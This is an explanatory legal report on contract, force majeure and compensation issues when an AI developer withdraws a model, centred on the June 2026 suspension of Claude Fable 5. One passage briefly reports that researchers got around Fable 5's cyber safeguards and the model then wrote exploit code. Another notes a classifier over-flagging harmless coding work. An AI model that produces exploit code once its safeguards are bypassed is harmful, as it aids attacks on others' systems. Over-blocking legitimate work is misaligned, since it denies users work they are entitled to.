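# Legal liability and compensation when a widely used AI model is shut down

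## Who could claim when an AI model is switched off, and what happened in June 2026?

Commercial AI models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT run on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and customers use them over the internet. A business can use a model through a chat window or build it into its own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer does not have a copy of the model in either case, so when the developer stops serving it, every product that depends on it fails or has to switch to a substitute.

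Contract law decides much of the liability for losses when an AI model is shut down, since most businesses that depend on a model have an agreement with the developer or an intermediary. Company and securities law govern what shareholders can claim, and constitutional and administrative law govern claims against a government that ordered the shutdown. Liability matters for AI safety because a developer may one day need to withdraw a dangerous model quickly, and could hesitate if it expected large compensation claims.

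### Voluntary shutdowns, ordered shutdowns and partial orders

In a *voluntary shutdown*, the developer withdraws a model without a legal order to do so. It may have discovered a danger, or it may want to avoid the cost of running an old product. In an *ordered shutdown*, a government legally requires the developer to withdraw the model from everyone. A *partial order* covers only some users, such as those of certain nationalities, but the developer may have to cut off all users to comply.

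A developer that chooses to shut down a model generally needs its contract to permit this. A developer that is ordered to shut one down can cite the order in its defense, and may have a claim against the government. The developer's position is less clear if the order covers only some customers but it cuts off all of them. Whether the law excuses cutting off the others depends partly on how hard it was to tell the two groups apart.

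### The possible claimants

A shutdown can harm people at several removes from the developer, and they would not all sue the same party.

| Claimant | What a shutdown costs it | Whom it could pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer | Its products and internal tools stop or get worse, and its engineers spend time moving to a substitute | The developer, or the government behind an order |
| Subscriber | Part of a fee paid in advance for access to the model | The developer |
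| Reseller, such as a cloud platform | Its margin on sales of the model, plus whatever it owes its own customers | The developer |
| Supplier, such as a provider of computing capacity | Income that depended on how much people used the model | The developer |
| Shareholder | Part of the value of the shares | The company or its directors |
| Developer | Revenue from the model, plus whatever it pays the other claimants | The government that gave the order |

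These losses overlap. If a cloud platform refunds its customers and then recovers the money from the developer, the developer has paid for the customers' loss once, through the platform. But a software firm whose product fails may owe its own clients compensation even when its contract with the developer gives it nothing back, in which case the firm bears the loss.

### Refunds and damages

A breach of contract is a failure, without legal excuse, to do what the contract promised. A customer suing over a shutdown therefore has to show that the developer promised to keep that particular model available. If the contract lets the developer withdraw a model at will, doing so is not a breach, however large the customer's loss.

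A refund returns the price of a service that the customer did not receive. A developer may owe one under the contract without having breached anything, or may give one out of goodwill. Damages for breach aim to put the injured party in the position it would be in if the other side had kept its promise, so they can far exceed the price.

Direct damages cover the loss that follows naturally from a breach of contract, typically the extra cost of buying a substitute. Consequential damages cover losses that arise from the customer's particular circumstances, such as sales it could not make. The classic case is *Hadley v Baxendale*, decided in England in 1854. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one, and the mill stood idle in the meantime. The court held that the owners could not recover their lost profits, because the carrier had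 no reason to know that the mill would stop without the shaft. American courts adopted the same test of foreseeability. It is harder for an AI developer to plead ignorance, because it sells its model to businesses so that they will build on it. This is one reason developers' contracts tend to exclude consequential damages and cap the rest.

In a hypothetical case, a company pays $9,000 for 30 days of access, and the developer breaches the contract by switching the model off for ten days. A prorated refund would be $3,000. If a substitute for the ten days costs $5,000, direct damages are $5,000, which includes the $3,000 the company had already paid for those days. If the company also loses a client worth $200,000 in profit, that loss is consequential and makes up almost all of the total.

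Courts also expect an injured party to take reasonable steps to limit its loss, a rule known as mitigation. For an AI model's customer, the obvious step is to switch to another model. A customer that could have switched in a day but waited three weeks would struggle to recover its losses for the whole three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 suspension was the first time a government's intervention took a generally available AI model offline, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The government's order was partial at first.

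On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

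On Friday, June 12, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued an order imposing a license requirement. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau can privately notify a single company by letter that a given item will require an export license from then on. The letter applied that requirement to foreign nationals wherever they were, which covered people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, as well as entities incorporated abroad. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain" because a person who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply never receives the model itself.

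Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and disabled both models for all customers the same day. The New York Times reported that the government had contacted the company earlier, at about 1:15 p.m., and given it roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

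Checking passports at log-in might not have been enough. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points out that the restriction could also cover API requests in which a customer's internal tool or automated agent passes along work from foreign employees whom Anthropic never sees. This supports Anthropic's explanation for the full shutdown, but an American company with an all-American staff still lost a service that the government had not forbidden it to use.

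On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export license, and that Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, but customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait somewhat longer.

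When customers regained access, the product included a new safety classifier, an automated filter that blocks suspect requests and hands them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging work more often than before. A customer that had relied on the June 9 version for such work could have argued that its loss continued after July 1.

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable for nearly three weeks. Few businesses can have built much around it in those three days, and those that had could return to the models they were using the week before. The losses of June 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a model that companies had depended on for a year were withdrawn.

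### What Anthropic offered its customers

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic apologized for the disruption but did not mention compensation. Soon afterwards, Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News*, citing Forbes, reported that people who had upgraded to the Pro, Max or Team plans between June 9 and June 14 could get prorated refunds if they canceled by June 20. The site could not confirm those dates on any official Anthropic page. It also noted that Anthropic's standard support documentation describes payments as non-refundable except as expressly provided, so the offer looks like an exception to the usual policy.

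The reported terms were narrow. Subscribers who had joined in May got nothing, even if they stayed for Fable 5. Those who qualified had to give up their whole plan, including the Claude models that still worked, to recover part of the fee, which was about $20 a month for the cheapest plan. The offer did not cover the cost of disrupted work.

When Fable 5 came back, Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it through July 7. After that, they would have to buy usage credits and pay for the model by how much they used it. This gave them fewer included days than Anthropic had originally offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. After complaints, Anthropic extended the period to July 12, as Android Authority reported in *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over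 early cutoff* (2026), and then to July 19. From July 20, Max plans and premium Team seats still included Fable 5, while Pro plans and standard Team seats moved to credits.

To ease that move, Anthropic gave Pro subscribers a one-time credit of $100, and Team plans $100 for each standard seat, up to $2,500 per organization. Subscribers had until August 2 to claim the credit and until September 17 to spend it. The eligibility rules in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* suggest that the credit was not compensation for the June suspension. Anyone who held a qualifying plan on July 19 could claim it, even if they had first subscribed the day before, but a person who had canceled in June because of the suspension could not.

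Enterprise customers got no comparable public offer for the outage. Anthropic may have privately given some of them credits or concessions, as suppliers often do after a bad outage, but none has become public. Two days after the shutdown, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya advised that most agreements with AI providers contain broad provisions permitting suspension for regulatory compliance, and that customers should find out what remedies they have, "if any" (Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026)). Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check customer commitments, data-handling restrictions and validation procedures before sending work to a substitute model, and a refund of fees would not cover the staff time needed for that review.

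### Investors and the developer

Anthropic was still a private company in June 2026, though it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month. A recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that the order could make investors less enthusiastic by raising doubts about whether the company could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept singling out its models. The forecasting firm FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead was about $627 billion during the ban and rose toward $720 billion after it ended, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures are one forecaster's model outputs, not actual losses, but they suggest that shareholders had far more at risk than subscribers, mostly in the bad scenarios.

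An investor who sued would also face the argument that the risk was obvious. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026). He said anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

Anthropic itself had a grievance against the government, but a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has reasons not to seek compensation from it. The company thought the order was a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. It complied, but sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue its case. By late June, with negotiations under way, a spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

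### The lawsuit over the suspension

One customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued the federal government, but not Anthropic, in Washington, D.C., on June 23. Legion builds drafting and case-management software for attorneys and depends on Anthropic's models. It is an American company, but its software team includes Canadian nationals who work from Canada, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. The order itself therefore barred some of Legion's engineers from the model, while any American colleagues lost access only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups.

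Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statutes. It also claimed a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5 model" under its agreement with Anthropic (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). Legion cited the contract to show what the government had taken from it, and did not accuse Anthropic of breach.

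Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said that it had lost the newest tool at the center of its development work overnight, that its engineers were sidelined, and that in such a fast-moving field it could never make up for the time lost while the model was unavailable. Some of this is hard to reconcile with three days of use and the continued availability of Opus 4.8. Pleading irreparable harm still made legal sense, because a plaintiff seeking an injunction normally has to show harm that money cannot repair. In a contract claim against Anthropic, much of the same harm would have counted as consequential loss.

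No customer is publicly known to have sued Anthropic over the suspension. An unrelated class action in California accuses the company of overselling its Max plans by delivering less usage than the advertised "5x" and "20x", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*.

Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in her firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit had been about whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, evidence or process. The case ended before the court answered that question.

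## What do customer contracts promise, and when do they let the developer stop?

Legion told the court that its agreement with Anthropic gave it a right to use Fable 5 specifically. Anthropic's standard contract for businesses offers little support for that claim. The *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, let customers use "the Services", meaning Anthropic's API and the other products sold on those terms, but do not name a model. Anthropic supplies the services "as available" and does not warrant that they will run without interruption. A customer that loses one Claude model but can still use the others has therefore received roughly what Anthropic promised.

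OpenAI promises more in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement. It commits to deliver its services for a fixed term set in the customer's order form, and warrants that they will match their documentation in all material respects. A customer could sue on either promise if OpenAI's whole API became unavailable without a legal excuse. If OpenAI withdrew a single model, the customer would have to argue that the model was the service it had bought. The order form overrides the rest of the agreement, so this argument is strong if the form names the model and weak if it covers only API access.

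A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that records changes in companies' terms. The text it captured in August 2026 matches the 2025 version on non-refundable fees, lost profits, and the customer's right to leave after a cut in functionality. ConductAtlas also records the promise to deliver the services for the full term. The 2025 clauses on suspension and liability reappear with modest changes in a contract between OpenAI and US government buyers, approved in April 2026. Those clauses probably still reflect OpenAI's usual position, but a business on the 2026 terms should check the suspension clause in its own copy.

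### Uptime promises and service credits

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise about availability. If the supplier misses the promised level, the customer usually receives a service credit, which is a discount on future fees. An SLA of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A model offline for 19 days of that month would have about 37% uptime.

Ordinary API customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have no such promise, according to Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*. Redress Compliance advises software buyers, so it has an interest in finding fault with standard terms, but the developers' own documents support its claim. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the standard tier as having "best-effort availability". Anthropic's Priority Tier targets 99.5% uptime for customers who commit to a specific model version for one to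 twelve months. The company no longer sells this tier, which does not support recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. A remaining Priority Tier customer would have a better claim than most, because it reserved capacity on a named version for a stated period. But the uptime figure is a target, not a guarantee, and Anthropic's documentation lists no credit for missing it.

These arrangements deal with ordinary outages. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API's availability at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. A 19-day shutdown lasts 456 hours, more than 20 times as long.

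OpenAI sells large customers a firmer promise. Under its *Scale Tier for API Customers*, an enterprise pays in advance for at least 30 days of capacity on one snapshot (a fixed version of a model), with a 99.9% uptime SLA. One unit of capacity on GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day. If OpenAI withdrew the snapshot halfway through the 30 days, it could hardly claim to have met the SLA by offering a different model. OpenAI also sells capacity on a named model under its *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, which covers GPT-5.6 and later models.

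Some SLAs cover speed instead of availability. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, eligible enterprise agreements may provide credits when responses are too slow, but Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra has no such SLA. Both developers leave newer, more capable models out of some of their service-level promises. If those models are also the most likely to need an emergency withdrawal, their customers will often be able to claim the least.

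A customer can get OpenAI's models with a standard SLA by buying them from a cloud company. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service includes a 99.9% monthly uptime commitment, according to Redress Compliance. This gives the customer a remedy without negotiation, though perhaps a small one. Cloud companies usually make the only remedy for downtime a credit, capped at a share of the month's bill. They also tend to exclude outages with causes outside their control, which would normally include a government order. If OpenAI voluntarily withdrew a model and Microsoft had to stop serving it, the customer and Microsoft could disagree about whether OpenAI's decision was outside Microsoft's control.

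Customers who buy Claude through a cloud company have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and for other services the customer gets from the platforms' owners. If a cloud platform was slower to restore Fable 5 in July 2026, a business that used it would have had to take up the extra days with the platform.

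### When the developer may suspend the service

Both developers' contracts clearly let them suspend service under a government order that covers everyone. Anthropic may suspend all or part of its services if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer, and it accepts no liability for any resulting loss. It must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the reason for the suspension no longer applies. It has also promised to obey the laws that apply to its services, so it could breach the contract by defying the order. OpenAI may suspend access if the law requires it to.

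The two clauses differ if a court later strikes down the order. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the law prohibited it from continuing, and a formal letter from a federal agency would normally justify that belief. OpenAI's right depends on what the law actually required. A customer could argue that an invalid order required nothing, but OpenAI would answer that its force majeure clause covers "governmental action". A partial order causes more trouble for Anthropic, because its right to suspend depends on whether the law forbids serving the particular customer.

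An informal request from an official is unlikely to satisfy either clause. If a developer withdraws a model after an agency raises concerns but issues no binding order, the shutdown is voluntary as far as its customers are concerned.

For a voluntary shutdown, Anthropic's most relevant ground is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". Suppose Anthropic finds that one of its models gives usable help with making a pathogen and that its filters cannot reliably prevent this. The API still works, and the people in danger are not parties to the contract. A risk to the services most naturally means a threat to their operation or security, and the word "attack" supports that reading. Anthropic could reply that a dangerous model also endangers the service, because it attracts criminals and could lead a government to close the service down. It could add that the contract requires only a reasonable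 belief that such a risk exists. This argument has some force, but it would mean that almost any serious business problem counts as a risk to the services. Anthropic's case would be much stronger if hackers were exploiting the model to reach other customers' data, or if the model had tampered with the company's own systems.

Two of Anthropic's other grounds for suspending service might help it. It can suspend a customer whose users break its usage policy, but this ground does not cover customers whose users comply. It can also suspend service if continuing would materially increase its costs. If Anthropic could keep the model safe only by paying for far more monitoring, the cost ground might cover a shutdown even if the safety ground did not.

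OpenAI's contract also allows suspension to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", which includes a credible risk of harm to a third party. But that risk must come from use of the services by the customer or its end users. A bank's use of the model to summarize loan files does not create a risk of a pandemic, even if another customer's use does. OpenAI would have a better argument for suspending the bank if the model were dangerous in ordinary use, for instance because any code it wrote contained security flaws. The company must also make reasonable efforts to tailor a suspension narrowly to the emergency, and customers would cite that duty against a blanket shutdown.

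OpenAI's *Business Terms* once had a clause that fitted the pathogen case. The version that the company's archive dates to November 2023 let OpenAI suspend access or terminate the agreement to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability to us, the Services, or any third party", regardless of whose use created the risk. By May 2025 OpenAI had narrowed the clause to risks from the customer's own use. Business customers would welcome the change, because the old wording let OpenAI cut them off over somebody else's conduct. But the change also made a safety shutdown harder to justify under the contract.

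If Anthropic shuts down a model for a reason outside its listed grounds for suspension, its special disclaimer of liability for suspensions does not apply. The customer could then argue that Anthropic, by listing the reasons for which it may suspend access, implicitly agreed not to suspend it for others. Anthropic would answer that it never promised uninterrupted access. Anthropic probably has the stronger argument if it withdraws only one model, and a weaker one if it closes the entire API.

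### Ending the contract or retiring a model

Anthropic can end its contract with any customer, for any reason, on 30 days' notice. Doing so ends the customer's access to every model, so it is a clumsy way to withdraw just one. Anthropic hardly needs this power for a planned retirement, because the contract does not name the model being retired.

The notice period still affects damages, because courts commonly limit a claim to what the injured party would have received if the other side had ended the contract lawfully. A customer that Anthropic cut off without warning could therefore expect compensation for about 30 days at most, even if it had planned to use the service for years.

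The May 2025 agreement gives OpenAI no equivalent right. Apart from a special rule for infringement claims, OpenAI can terminate only if the customer fails to fix a material breach within 30 days, becomes insolvent, or closes its business. A customer three months into a one-year term can therefore expect nine more months of service.

OpenAI would rely on its right to update the services to retire a single model. If an update materially reduces the services' functionality, OpenAI must tell the customer by email. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice if it does. Five business days is very little time to test a substitute model, let alone rewrite software around it.

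Leaving could also be expensive. Many large customers commit to a minimum level of spending in exchange for a discount. Under the 2025 agreement, any unpaid part of that commitment is due immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer terminated "for cause". A customer that leaves because OpenAI retired its preferred model may not meet that condition, since OpenAI was entitled to make the change. If it had committed $12 million for the year and paid $4 million so far, it could owe the other $8 million for a service it no longer wants. It would have a good argument that these terms make its right to leave worthless, but few companies would want to rely on that argument in a dispute. Most would stay and move to another OpenAI model.

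Models in early release are much easier to withdraw. Anthropic limits its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is less. It can also discontinue programs that give selected customers access to restricted models, with whatever notice the program's terms require. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) disclaim any warranty that a beta service will be generally available or uninterrupted. A developer unsure about a new model can therefore keep its legal exposure low by releasing the model as a beta before customers depend on it.

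### Refunds and limits on damages

| | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of fees | No refund clause | None, unless the law or another clause provides for one |
| Cost of a substitute | Excluded | Not expressly excluded |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
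| Effect of gross negligence or willful misconduct | No exception in the contract | Lifts the cap and the exclusion of lost profits |

Anthropic's contract excludes the cost of substitutes, normally recoverable as direct damages, along with lost profits and lost revenue. A customer that wins its case against Anthropic may therefore recover little more than the price of the days it missed. The customer could argue that the clause excludes substitute costs only where they count as indirect losses, because the list comes after the words "consequential, incidental, special, indirect, or exemplary damages". Courts often resolve such ambiguities against the party that wrote the contract, but under Anthropic's contract neither side counts as the drafter.

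OpenAI's contract lets customers claim more. They can recover the cost of a substitute up to the liability cap, and the cap does not apply in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. Whether a deliberate shutdown could count as willful misconduct depends on the general law as well as the contract.

OpenAI uses the term "service credits" for both prepaid and promotional balances. Under its *Service credit terms* (2026), customers cannot turn a prepaid balance back into cash except where the law requires it, and the balance normally expires after a year. A customer whose preferred model is shut down would usually have to spend the remaining balance on another model.

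OpenAI promises a refund for one type of withdrawal. If someone claims that a service infringes a copyright or patent, and OpenAI cannot practicably get a license or change the service, it may terminate the agreement but must refund prepaid fees for unused services. The 2025 agreement has no such promise for a service that OpenAI withdraws because it is dangerous. Adding one would cost OpenAI little, since it would return money only for service it had not supplied.

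Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes to arbitration and bar customers from joining class actions. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal talks first, and OpenAI requires 60. If at least 25 customers with the same lawyers file similar claims against OpenAI within 90 days of each other, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. Batching would make claims after a mass shutdown cheaper to bring. But arbitrators seldom publish their decisions, so the meaning of a phrase like "a risk to the Services" could stay unsettled even after hundreds of cases.

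Anthropic's contract leaves both sides free to seek injunctions and other equitable relief, so a customer could ask a judge to order Anthropic to turn a model back on. Judges are reluctant to make a company keep performing a complicated service, and they would be even more reluctant if the company had evidence that the service was dangerous.

### What large buyers have negotiated

Large companies often negotiate their own contracts and keep them confidential. Two public examples of negotiated terms come from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies. They show how much the developers will concede to an important buyer.

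The agreement the GSA approved on April 30, 2026 follows OpenAI's standard text but adds several protections for the government. If OpenAI discontinues a service that an agency has contracted for, the agency gets a pro rata refund of fees for what it has not used. A suspension can last only as long as reasonably necessary to deal with its cause. The agreement also drops the rule that unpaid minimum commitments fall due on termination. A material reduction in services takes effect for the government only after an authorized official consents.

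The consent clause has no exception for safety. OpenAI could still suspend access if the law required it or if the agency's own use created a Security Emergency. But if OpenAI itself decided that a model was too dangerous and withdrew it from everyone, it might need each agency's permission to avoid a breach. One part of the government could then press OpenAI to keep a model running while another considered banning it.

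Anthropic's 2025 version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* for federal agencies gives the company no right to terminate at will, though agencies may have negotiated different terms since. Unless the agency or the reseller has broken its obligations, Anthropic can suspend service only temporarily, and only because of a risk to or attack on the services. If Anthropic stops supporting a country where an agency is using Claude, the agency gets six months to move, unless the law forbids it. Anthropic kept its complete disclaimer of liability for suspensions, so agencies have more certainty about when they could lose service but no greater right to compensation if they do.

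The agencies bought Claude through a reseller, Carahsoft, and Anthropic could cut off an agency if Carahsoft failed to pay Anthropic for that agency's service. A private company that buys a model through an intermediary should check for a similar clause.

A private buyer with enough leverage could ask for similar terms and an order form that names the model. The developer could ask for something in return, such as an express right to withdraw a model immediately when it reasonably believes the model endangers the public. That right would remove the doubt about what counts as a risk to the services, and pairing it with a prorated refund would return money to the customer that the standard contracts let the developer keep.

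### One customer's 19-day outage

A hypothetical insurance company pays a developer $12 million a year, in advance, for a model that processes its claims. The developer switches the model off for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026. During that time the company spends $800,000 on a worse substitute and still loses $5 million in profit because it cannot handle its usual volume of business.

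| Item | Amount | Does the company get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prorated refund | About $625,000 | Only if the contract or the law provides for it, or as a gesture of goodwill |
| Service credit of 25% of one month's fee | $250,000 | Only with an SLA that covers this outage |
| Cost of the substitute | $800,000 | Possibly from OpenAI if it breached the contract; excluded by Anthropic |
| Lost profit | $5 million | Excluded by both, subject to OpenAI's exceptions |
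| Liability cap | $12 million | Sets a maximum, and is not a payment |

The refund is 19/365 of the annual fee. The credit is smaller because it is a quarter of a month's fee, although the company had no service for almost two-thirds of a month. If the outage ran across the end of a month, the company might get a credit for both months. A refund or a credit would reduce any damages for the same days, so the company could not add the rows together.

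If the developer were ordered to shut the model down for everyone, the company would probably recover no damages under either developer's standard contract. If the developer shut it down voluntarily for public safety, the company would have to prove a breach. Against Anthropic, it might then recover only the $625,000 it had paid for the missing days. Against OpenAI, it could claim the $800,000 cost of a substitute, which already includes the value of those days. The $12 million cap would not reduce either claim, because the cost of the substitute and the lost profit together come to only $5.8 million. A customer that paid only for what it used would have no fee to recover for the 19 days.

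The two contracts would differ more if the withdrawal were permanent. Suppose the company had nine months left on its term and the only adequate replacement cost $1.3 million a month instead of the $1 million it was paying. Its extra cost over the nine months would be $2.7 million. If OpenAI had broken a promise to supply that model for the full year, the company could claim the whole amount. Anthropic could have ended the contract on 30 days' notice, so the claim against it would be about $300,000, even if the exclusion of substitute costs did not apply.

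## When does force majeure or impracticability excuse a shutdown?

A developer needs an excuse for a shutdown only if it has broken a promise, which can happen when it has committed to keep a model available and its suspension clause does not cover its reason for stopping. A *force majeure clause* is a contract term that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. *Impracticability* is a rule of general contract law that can excuse a party even without such a clause. The party seeking either excuse has to prove it.

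### What a force majeure clause requires

To excuse a shutdown, a force majeure clause must first cover the event that caused it. Anthropic's clause relieves either party of liability for a failure "to the extent caused by circumstances beyond its reasonable control", but gives no examples. OpenAI's clause mentions "governmental action", which is safer for a developer facing a government order because some courts read these clauses narrowly.

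New York's courts are known for reading force majeure clauses narrowly. In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987), a roller-skating rink's lease required the company running it to carry $1 million of liability insurance. During an insurance crisis, the company could not find an insurer willing to cover a rink for that much. The lease excused delays caused by strikes, restrictive government regulations and several other events, "or other similar causes beyond the control of such party". The New York Court of Appeals held that a clause ordinarily excuses only the events it specifically includes, and that general words after a list cover only events of the same kind. The company lost its lease because the listed events interrupted daily business, while the insurance protected the landlord, so failing to get insurance was a different kind of event.

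That list would have included a government order but not a developer's discovery that its own model is dangerous, which does not resemble a strike or a storm either. Anthropic's clause has no list to compare an event with. A customer could argue that a clause with no examples specifically includes nothing, but then the clause would have no effect. The law firm Withers cites a 2022 ruling under New York law that COVID-19 and the governor's orders closing businesses were "circumstances beyond our or your control". However, California law governs most of Anthropic's contracts, and Irish law governs those with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

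California is stricter about whether the event was beyond the party's control. In *Oosten v. Hay Haulers*, a 1955 dispute over a milk contract, the Supreme Court of California required a party to show that performance became impossible or unreasonably expensive despite its "skill, diligence and good faith". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that rule in *Nissho-Iwai Co., Ltd. v. Occidental Crude Sales, Inc.* (1984). It held that a party must not have caused the event and must have taken reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the clause lists the event by name. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Shell Oil Company*, the same court later described this as a requirement that California imposes regardless of the contract's wording. Under California law, then, even if the clause lists "governmental action", the developer must still show that it could not reasonably have avoided the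 order.

The event must also have caused the failure to perform. In *Nissho-Iwai*, Occidental had promised a Japanese company 750,000 barrels of Libyan oil a month. A Libyan export embargo ended in December 1975, but a broken pipeline kept the oil from flowing until May 1976. According to testimony, Occidental had left the line disconnected during the embargo because it did not want to pay for repairs until it had settled with Libya. The court found enough evidence for the jury to conclude that the breakdown was within Occidental's control. Similarly, if an AI developer gave a suspended model's computing capacity to other products and then needed two months to get it back after the government lifted the order, the order would not excuse those two months.

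Many contracts excuse a party only if it gives prompt notice. Anthropic's force majeure clause doesn't require notice, though its suspension clause requires reasonable efforts to notify customers. In *US-Iran Conflict* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker advises companies to follow any notice conditions strictly and to keep records of what they did to limit the disruption. An AI developer would record the substitute models it offered and its attempts to restore service.

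The notice also has to be true. Occidental falsely told its customer that production restrictions had made the September 1975 cargo unavailable. A jury found fraud, but the appeals court reversed that verdict because the customer had not shown that the fraud caused losses separate from the breach. A developer that retired a model because it was too expensive to run, but blamed regulators, would risk the same accusation.

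### The rules that apply without a clause

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts summarizes American contract law, and courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach* reproduces its basic rule on impracticability, section 261. A party's duty ends if an event makes performance impracticable without that party's fault and both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. The parties can agree otherwise.

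Under Section 264, as quoted by Reed Smith (2020), a government order that makes performance impracticable counts as an event the parties assumed would not happen, so the developer does not have to prove that assumption separately. Reed Smith describes the rule as one for cases where the parties had little or no reason to expect a change in the law. Fable 5's first customers fit that description, but a customer that signed a contract in late 2026 could argue that the developer knew such orders were possible and promised uninterrupted service anyway.

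Section 1511 of the California Civil Code does not mention foreseeability. It excuses performance prevented "by the operation of law", even if the contract says otherwise. A customer whose contract promised service regardless of any government order might therefore be unable to collect damages if an order shut the model down. The section also excuses a failure that results from an "irresistible, superhuman cause", unless the parties expressly agreed otherwise. This means a natural event such as an earthquake, so a developer could not use it to excuse shutting down a model because it was better than people at hacking.

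Section 1511 excuses a party only "to the extent to which" the cause operates. Anthropic's clause has a similar limit. These limits matter mainly when an order covers only some users, rather than when the law forbids the whole service.

### Orders that cover everyone

An ordered shutdown is the easiest to excuse, because the developer would break the law by continuing and has no other way to supply the same model.

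The order may turn out to be invalid, which is what Legion argued about the June 2026 order. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods but influences courts in other contract cases, excuses good-faith compliance with a government order even if the order later proves invalid. The Restatement is similar, but under it the party should also have tried in good faith, where appropriate, to avoid the order's application. Anthropic objected publicly and sent staff to Washington to argue its case, so it could probably meet that condition.

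Anthropic could also prove that there was an order. *The Off Switch*, by a lawyer at Chamberlain Hrdlicka, stated that Anthropic had received only verbal notice. But Anthropic described a letter, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it.

A developer can lose the excuse if it brought the shutdown order on itself. In *Nissho-Iwai*, Occidental believed that Libya had violated their agreement in a dispute over production limits, so it withheld $117 million that it owed in taxes, royalties and payments for oil. Libya warned that it would embargo the company's exports if it did not pay, and then did. Occidental argued that it could insist on its legal rights without losing the protection of the force majeure clause. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that if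 Libya had unlawfully demanded five extra dollars, Occidental should have paid them to keep its promise to its customer. Only "extreme and unreasonable" expense or loss would have justified refusing. The court upheld the finding of breach but ordered a new trial on the amount of damages.

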